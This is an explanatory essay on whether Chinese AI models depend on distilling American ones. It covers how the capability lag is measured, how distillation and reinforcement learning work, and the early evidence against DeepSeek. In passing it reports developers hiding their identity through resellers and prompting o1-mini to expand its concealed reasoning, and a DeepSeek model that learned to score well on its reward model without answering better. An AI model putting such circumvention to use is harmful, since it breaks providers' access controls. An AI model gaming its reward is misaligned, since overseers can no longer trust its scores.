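# Does Chinese AI progress depend on taking technology from Western AI companies, and what can security do about it?

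## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and how could technology reach them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come mostly from two countries. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, and a group of Chinese companies follows some months behind. The reason the Chinese companies stay so close is disputed. The strongest official statement of the American view is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published in September 2026 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies write that Chinese campaigns of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, "form the core—not merely a supplement—of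 their AI development strategy". Moonshot AI, one of the companies they accuse, has responded that its Kimi K3 model improved through an original architecture and not by distilling existing models, as 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since the agencies work to protect American security and Moonshot has a product to sell.

### The Chinese developers

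The advisory accuses six companies. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and released the larger V4 Pro in April 2026. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. It released K3 in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro in October. MiniMax and StepFun are in Shanghai.

The sixth, Z.AI, makes the GLM models. It writes its own name as Z.ai and was called Zhipu AI until recently. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so its finances are public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million and its market value in July 2026 as $65 billion. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body and the source of several measurements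 below.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot, is also a large developer but is not among the six. In December 2025, CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of Chinese AI. By October 2026, the phone maker Xiaomi had a model that *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) listed among the leaders K3.1 Pro had just overtaken.

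Most of these companies publish the weights of their main models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers.

### How developers build a model

In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, which takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The resulting base model contains a lot of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer then trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds, for instance when a program it wrote passes a set of tests. Developers call everything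 after pre-training "post-training".

Some of the most recent gains in Chinese models come from post-training alone, according to the companies. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis reports that the company credits every improvement to post-training. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro also shares its base model with K3. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot says it gave the newer model far more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

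The stages of training matter to the dispute because outside help can contribute to one stage but not another. Developers can use answers taken from an American model directly as examples for fine-tuning, but those answers do not supply the chips needed for pre-training.

### The routes by which technology can move

There are five main routes, and their legal standing varies a good deal.

- Distillation. The technique is lawful and common, and the agencies themselves call it legitimate. The quarrel is over access. American companies restrict who may use their models and for what, and the advisory describes Chinese developers getting round those limits through resellers that hide the customer's identity. That breaks the providers' terms of use. Washington regards it as stealing, in the summary of Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, who also doubts that the government's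 countermeasures will trouble the Chinese companies much. Whether it is theft in law, and not only a breach of contract, is disputed.
- Stolen or leaked weights and trade secrets. A thief who copied a developer's unreleased weights would have the whole model, where distillation gives only an imitation. Theft of this kind is a crime in the United States, whether the thief breaks in from outside or works for the company.
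- Open weights and published papers. Anyone may study these, and may build on them within the terms of the licence. The border with distillation is blurred: one of the models that the agencies say Moonshot distilled is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.
- People. Engineers change employers and countries, and take their skills with them. This is lawful until they also take confidential files.
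- Chips. US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Buying the chips that the rules allow is lawful, and smuggling the others is a crime. A House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation, which ASIS International describes, found China using both legal and illegal means to build up its chip production and its AI.

### How testers measure the gap

A gap in months is a difference in capability converted into time. Testers start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a way to mark the answers. A plain average of benchmark scores is a poor measure, because five more points on an easy test may mean much less than five more on a hard one. Item response theory, a method from the study of school examinations, deals with this by estimating the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026) used the simplest version when it evaluated DeepSeek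 V4 Pro:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. The chance rises to 73 percent when capability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 95 percent when it does so by three. Given a table of which models solved which tasks, a computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the table.

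The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. It adds one quantity, a slope for each benchmark, as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the capability at which a model would score 50 percent on the benchmark, and α is the slope. The steeper the slope, the better the benchmark separates models of similar strength. A model can get a capability score without taking every benchmark. On this scale, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158.

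The gap can then be converted into months in two ways. The backward-looking gap is the time since the American frontier first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the level of today's American frontier. The first can be calculated from release dates and scores, while the second is a forecast. The two can differ sharply. If an American company released a far better model tomorrow, the forward-looking gap would grow, but the backward-looking gap would stay the same because the date when the frontier passed the Chinese level would not change. Figures in the press are nearly always backward-looking, as are those below unless otherwise noted.

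### The estimates

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in those years was American. For 2026, Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight models of any nationality and the closed frontier at four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so this figure is also a fair guide to the Chinese gap.

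CAISI estimated a longer lag, reporting in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and performed at the level of GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model had performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model CAISI tested, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of success, so if V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93 percent chance.

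The eight-month estimate depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro came close to the American models, and sometimes passed them, on the mathematics and science benchmarks. Nearly all of its deficit came from three others: a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2 (46 percent against 79 for GPT-5.5), a programming test called PortBench (44 against 78) and a set of hacking challenges (32 against 71). These three tests carried about half the weight, because CAISI weighted five fields equally and V4 Pro's result in two of them, abstract reasoning and cyber, came from a single benchmark. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. It built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so nobody outside can repeat the test. CAISI is also part of a government that has taken a side in the dispute. The simple formula also treats every task as equally good at distinguishing between models.

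Some of these criticisms have fair replies. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose what to print in its own report. Private tests also have an advantage, since no developer can have trained on the answers. I would therefore keep the eight-month figure, but read it as the gap on unfamiliar and long-running tasks, with mathematics and science much closer.

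CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 also found a lag, but a smaller one. It rated the model, released in June 2026, level overall with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of about six months. On PortBench, CAISI measured the model well below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed a coding ability between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed to have closed the gap on the benchmarks Moonshot published, but it clearly trailed the best American models in government tests of hacking skills. On Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by the British and American government testers, covers only hacking and doesn't estimate the gap in months. In a simulated attack on a company network,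 K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 never achieved full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and they called the results preliminary.

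The most careful early estimate of K3's general ability comes from scaling01, a pseudonymous blogger, who computed a provisional ECI score of 155.5 from the benchmarks then available. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, which implies a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. This range is somewhat too narrow, because the score has a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with Epoch AI's scores for American models, the low end implies a gap of roughly seven months and the high end roughly three.

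The same author also projected when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which has an estimated ECI of 161. Extending the Chinese trend line gave March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, while the individual trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. In cyber, at least, Chinese models seem to be catching up faster than that. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. In July, the institute had put the open-weight lag in cyber at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it judges that the lag has broadly held since.

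The latest general estimate is that Chinese models are about three months behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December K3.1 Pro matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier on the Progress Index from the commercial testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread reflects real change between 2023 and 2026, but much of it does not, since estimates differ even for the same model. The table adds figures from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index.

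| Model | Yardstick | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's benchmarks | about 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | 2.2 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Kimi K3 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 | Raschka |
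| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

The Intelligence Index gives the shortest gap each time. According to scaling01, 58 percent of its weight is on agent tasks and short coding problems, which are commercially useful, highly visible and easy to train for with reinforcement learning. The gap also differs between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers may have trained on the public tests, by accident or on purpose, or the private tests may cover skills in which open models are weaker. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

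The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. Companies release models at intervals, so the gap shrinks on the day of a Chinese release and then grows by a day every day until the next one. Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro includes the 29 days between 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 3 December. The gap on 4 November was 64 days. Customers could already use the model through Moonshot's API on 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the gap on that date was 52 days.

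On the other hand, the true gap may be larger than these estimates because American companies hold some models back. All the estimates date the frontier by public release or announcement, and Raschka warns that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, only in June. If the February version was already as good as the one Anthropic later described, a Chinese model that reached that level would look about three and a half months closer to Anthropic than it was. Chinese companies also test models privately before release, which offsets part of the error, though scaling01 thinks American safety testing takes longer and may add about a month to the true gap.

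In late 2026, Chinese models are therefore probably three to five months behind Western ones on broad public measures, and further behind on private tests and when compared with unreleased Western models.

### What a steady lag can and cannot show

A lag of this kind could come from copying, slower independent work or a shortage of chips. A developer that depended on American models would have to wait for each one to appear, collect its answers, train on them and test the result, which takes months. A developer that worked alone and somewhat more slowly would also reach each milestone some months late. So would one with equally good ideas and fewer chips, because its experiments and training runs would take longer. In any case, following is easier than leading, because the leader's success shows which directions are worth the effort.

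A delay of several months is not in itself a sign of copying, because American companies that are not in first place also lag. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro, and export controls don't keep chips from Amazon. In July, scaling01 found Google behind the leading Chinese companies on the Intelligence Index.

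The lag isn't evidence against copying in general, either. It is some evidence against the idea that Chinese companies regularly obtain the weights of current frontier models, since a company that ran stolen weights could match the frontier almost at once, though it might hide the fact. The lag doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, and more than one could be true. A company short of chips has more reason to train on another model's answers because, as the agencies point out, this practice, called distillation, cuts both the time and the cost of development. Scarce compute could therefore lengthen the lag while distillation shortens it, and the number of months would reflect only the net effect.

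## How does distillation work, and what can it transfer?

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. The method began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out to compress a large network that was too slow to serve to many users into a small one that needed less computation. American companies now complain of a practice with the same name, but it works differently because an outsider sees only the text the teacher produces.

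### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

A network that classifies images computes a number for every class, the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, q_i is the resulting probability, and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network might mistake for a garbage truck but hardly ever for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0, and those of a half-trained student are 6, 3 and 3.

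| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| Student, T = 4 | 51.4% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

From the label "BMW" alone, the student learns only that "truck" and "carrot" are wrong. The teacher's probabilities for those two answers also show that this car looks more like a truck than a carrot. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities are too small to affect training, but at 4 they are large enough to do so.

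He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the modern form of the quantity that training tries to reduce. In slightly simpler notation:

loss = (1 − α) × (−log s) + α × T² × Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The first part is ordinary training, where s is the probability the student gives to the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The second part compares the teacher's softened probabilities, p, with the student's, q, and is zero when they match. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts, and the factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. In the example the sum comes to 0.16. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the difference between p and q, so it raises the logit for the BMW, lowers the truck's a little and lowers the carrot's two and a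 half times as much. Training on the label alone would have lowered the truck's and the carrot's logits equally.

The extra information helps a lot. When Hinton and colleagues tested two networks on a standard set of handwritten digits, the large one made 67 errors and the small one made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After one correction to its general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what resembles a 3 from the large network's probabilities for other digits.

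A language model does the same thing with tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up its vocabulary. At each position in a text, it gives every token a probability of coming next, and a student can learn to match all of these probabilities. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary. An ordinary API provides neither. It returns the text without the probabilities of the alternatives, as *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points out about ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what developers do.

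### What developers do with an API

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough public account of the process in *OpenThoughts*. They tested each step in more than 1,000 experiments. They used open-weight teacher models, but the steps are the same with a closed one.

1. Choose the questions. The team compared 62 sources of questions in programming, mathematics and science. The best programming source produced a student that scored 17 points higher on average than the worst one did. Adding more sources soon made the student worse, so the team kept one or two per subject. It then selected the hardest questions, using small OpenAI models to judge the difficulty.
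2. Collect the answers. The teacher answered each question 16 times, and each answer included the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before the final result.
3. Filter the answers. Developers commonly throw out wrong ones, for instance by running the code or comparing results. Guha and colleagues tried many filters, found that none clearly beat keeping everything, and dropped the step.
4. Fine-tune the student. The final set had 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were mathematics. The student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), learned to predict the teacher's text one token at a time.

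In the formula above, α is now zero and the teacher's token replaces the correct label. The student gets one token per position, whereas the 2015 method would have given it a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Developers make up for the lost information by training on more of the teacher's text.

The second step is harder with closed models because the companies usually hide the reasoning trace. In the 2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on, and that developers get the reasoning by circumventing the API's intended behaviour.

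### Teachers as graders and as writers of tasks

A teacher model can also grade the student's work. A simple check can confirm an answer in mathematics or programming, but not the quality of an essay or a piece of advice. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, describes how the company built one using its own DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. V3 compared each pair of answers to the same question four times, with the order shuffled so that position would not affect the result. DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, which required at least 264,000 judgments.

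A developer could use a closed American model as the judge, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of using Claude for grading. However, having such a model grade every attempt during training would be much more expensive. DeepSeek's figures imply that R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, wrote about 5.3 million answers during its training, which DeepSeek graded with simple rules. Lambert considers the strongest American models unaffordable for this purpose and graders in general "messy". DeepSeek also found that when it trained for too long on preference scores from its own reward model, the model being trained began to find ways to score well without answering better.

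The teacher model can also write the questions. Gudibande and colleagues started with ten questions and answers, showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, and obtained 6,000 more in the same style. Training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, takes more than questions. It requires complete tasks, such as a software project with a fault and tests that show whether the fault has been fixed. Lambert says that finding such tasks is now often the hardest part of the work. They are also unusually useful to a developer with its own chips, because the student can practise on them by reinforcement learning without seeing the teacher's solutions.

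### An early attempt to copy o1

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Two months later, Huang, Zou and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University openly described distilling it in *O1 Replication Journey* (2024). They wrote that many groups were already doing this without disclosing it, and reported two experiments of their own.

The first was in competition mathematics. The team took olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the existing solutions in longer, more detailed steps. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B on the rewritten solutions to get it used to the format, and then on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from OpenAI's model. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the team prompted o1-mini to expand the summary into full working, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024),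 a review of attempts to reproduce o1.

The student solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The paper's title refers to surpassing OpenAI's o1-preview, but that model solved 12, only one fewer. The teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The paper's comparison doesn't include a score for the Qwen model before training, so it is unclear how much distillation improved the result.

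In the second experiment, the team tested whether training on mathematics would change the model in other areas. They picked about 5,000 of the distilled solutions that contained reflection and self-correction and translated them into Chinese with GPT-4o mini. They then fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the resulting 10,750 examples in both languages.

| Test | Before | After |
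|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions, LIMA set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Open-ended questions, Auto-J set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| Resisting false claims in the question | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Chinese factual questions, ChineseFactEval | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Chinese factual questions, Chinese SimpleQA | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| English factual questions, SimpleQA | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Safety, Flames | 91.0 | 92.5 |
| Safety, WildSafety | 92.0 | 86.5 |

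The model became better at open-ended questions and less likely to accept a false premise, but its factual accuracy fell. It sometimes pretended to consult a search engine and made up the results. The team attributes the drop on WildSafety to training data that contained nothing about safety. The largest gains should be treated with some caution because they are based on three experts' marks on only 100 questions, and longer, better organised answers can earn higher marks without being more correct. Still, training on a few thousand solved mathematics problems changed how a large model answered questions about programming and planning.

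### DeepSeek's students

The clearest measurements of what a student model keeps from its teacher come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own R1 in January 2025. It fine-tuned several smaller open models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. The table gives the percentage of problems each Qwen student solved in a single attempt. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

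| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest of these students kept most of R1's score with about a twentieth of its 671 billion parameters. The smallest student's losses were uneven. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o, which solved 9.3 percent, but scored well below GPT-4o's 49.9 percent on the science questions. The starting model also mattered. A 70-billion-parameter student based on Meta's Llama did no better on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student.

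Distillation requires far less text than pre-training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens. Pre-training even a 7-billion-parameter model such as Olmo 3 uses about 6 trillion, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

R1 and its students are now old, and open recipes have since improved on them. Guha and colleagues' student model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek's student of the same size. They also report a 20.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, but this is less certain because they measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2 percent, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1 percent for the same model. Using DeepSeek's figure, the lead is under five points.

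The newest recipes teach whole sequences of actions. For *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) recorded a teacher model (Z.ai's GLM-4.7 in most experiments) working through tasks at a computer terminal, then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 100,000 of these records. The student's average score across seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. Its score on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects, rose from 29.1 to 54.0 percent. Results depended heavily on the choice of training tasks. In a comparison of 95 ways to generate them, a small student model scored 32 percent on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified problems with the best method for that benchmark, and zero with the method that ranked last overall.

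Distillation is one of several training stages for Olmo 3, an American model whose makers publish the data as well as the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. The version that answers without showing its reasoning learned from about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, some of them from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Chinese developers are therefore not the only ones who train on the output of closed American models.

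### Style, skills and facts

In 2023 there was good reason to think that distillation through an API hardly worked. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models did not improve on benchmarks of knowledge, programming and problem solving, and sometimes they got worse.

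The 2023 imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, they did the same 13 percent of the time before imitation training and 81 percent afterwards, which is about how often ChatGPT gives a list again when asked the same question. They also picked up its confident tone and its habit of refusing offensive requests. Raters without expert knowledge did not notice that many of the models' confident answers were wrong.

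Narrow imitation worked far better. The team tested its models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer:

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT examples of this kind of question | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The 13-billion-parameter model closed most of the gap when it imitated one skill, but fell further behind when it imitated everything. Gudibande and colleagues' explanation is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge in pre-training, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If they are right, training a model to repeat facts it has never learned may teach it to guess. They conclude that open developers should build better base models instead of using imitation as a shortcut.

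The R1 students gained a great deal of real ability from imitation, which seems to contradict this, but they were trained under different conditions. Their base models were much stronger than the Llama models of early 2023, and they had billions of tokens to learn from. They also learned from full reasoning traces, while the earlier imitators had mostly seen finished answers. A trace shows how to break up a problem and check a result, and a model with enough background knowledge can apply that to new problems. No experiment has isolated how much each of these changes contributed. The results are consistent with the 2023 paper, which said that broad imitation would need a better base model or far more data.

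Facts remain hard to transfer. The Shanghai student lost accuracy on factual questions, and DeepSeek's smallest students lost less performance in mathematics than in science. Experiments by He and colleagues at Meta and the University of Washington found a likely reason, using the full method, where the student sees the teacher's probabilities. They distilled larger Olmo 2 models into a one-billion-parameter model already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its reasoning improved, but it learned facts more slowly than it would have from ordinary training on the same text.

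The explanation is that the teacher's confidence varies. In mathematics, it usually puts most of its probability on one next token, which gives the student a clear signal. For an obscure fact, it spreads the probability over many tokens. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67 percent of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5 percent of those it was least certain about, so the facts still to be learned were the ones the teacher taught worst. When the team used the teacher only where it was confident and the original text everywhere else, reasoning scores were 71 percent higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was only one percentage point lower. The student was very small by current standards, and a developer working through an API cannot see the teacher's confidence. Still, the result fits the others in showing that procedures transfer well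 but knowledge has to come mostly from pre-training.

### The best model is not always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues found that the model with the highest benchmark scores does not necessarily produce the best training data. R1 beat Alibaba's smaller QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of engineering entrance questions, yet models trained on QwQ's answers did better than those trained on R1's. Some models' answers were useless as training data for particular subjects. Models trained on programming answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 0.5 percent on programming tests, compared with 29.5 percent for models trained on QwQ's answers. Raoof and colleagues found the same with agents in 2026.

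Nobody has a good general explanation of why some models make better teachers than others, and developers find out by trial. Lambert reports in Interconnects that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's output unexpectedly made a student worse. He adds that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have had great difficulty switching to the strongest teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. This weakens the common assumption in the debate about China that each new American model is immediately a better teacher for rivals' models. A new model can still be valuable where it has a skill that no other model has. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead, where a first set of good answers would give a follower somewhere to start.

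### Why reinforcement learning limits distillation

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind that relies on automatic checks, depends on the student's own attempts. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, shows why. For each question the model writes a group of answers, 16 in the case of R1, and a program gives each a reward r. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the group:

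A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write answers like the wrong ones. The developer has to generate the attempts with its own model, because training corrects that model's mistakes and another model makes different ones. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing used in reinforcement learning. A company therefore needs chips for this stage, however many answers it collects from Claude.

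Distillation can, however, prepare a model for reinforcement learning. When all 16 answers are wrong, every value in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can help the model succeed sometimes, so that it can then learn through reinforcement learning. Lambert describes this as the main use of distillation today, and as the start of a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning.

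DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning and distillation on the same Qwen base model, which has 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6 percent when it was fine-tuned on R1's answers instead. For a developer with a small model and access to a better one, distillation is clearly cheaper. But R1 had acquired its ability through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, and someone had to pay for that training first. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the present limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

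A distilled model can sometimes surpass its teacher, although Huang and colleagues argue that it never can. Lambert recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A student model can also learn from several teachers, or continue training with reinforcement learning after it has used all of the teacher's answers. Huang and colleagues' claim holds better for a developer that only imitates one model.

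In 2026 a different kind of distillation has become common in Chinese models, and it cannot use an American teacher at all. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, from Xiaomi and Peking University, describe a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. A developer first fine-tunes one general model. It then makes several copies and trains each by reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. Finally it uses these specialists to teach a single student. The student writes the answers itself, and the specialist for that field rates every token y:

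value of y = log(teacher's probability of y) − log(student's probability of y)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the student gives it 10 percent, the value is +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 1 percent and the student gives it 20 percent, the value is −3.0. The student gets feedback on every token it writes, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would give it one score at the end.

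Ma and colleagues tested this on a Qwen model in three fields. On average, the student recovered 94 percent of the specialists' improvement over the general model, compared with 88 percent for reinforcement learning on all three fields together and 82 percent for fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers. The student's advantage over fine-tuning was largest in software engineering, but fine-tuning did slightly better at instruction following.

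Training requires the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Training is also much more stable when teacher and student descend from the same model. So in practice, developers use their own models as teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way, along with Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2. When a Chinese technical report mentions distillation, it may well mean this internal kind. Answers from an American model could still enter the training data at the first stage, when the developer fine-tunes the general model from which all the specialists and the student descend.

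## What is the evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models?

Chinese developers have almost certainly trained models on answers from American ones. Chinese researchers describe doing so in published papers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all reported Chinese companies doing it through their services. Toner (2026), who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, called the evidence strong in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. It is much less certain which Chinese models benefited. The American companies rely mainly on records of who used their services, and they have published their conclusions but not the records.

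### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

OpenAI began to complain privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI's models. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1.

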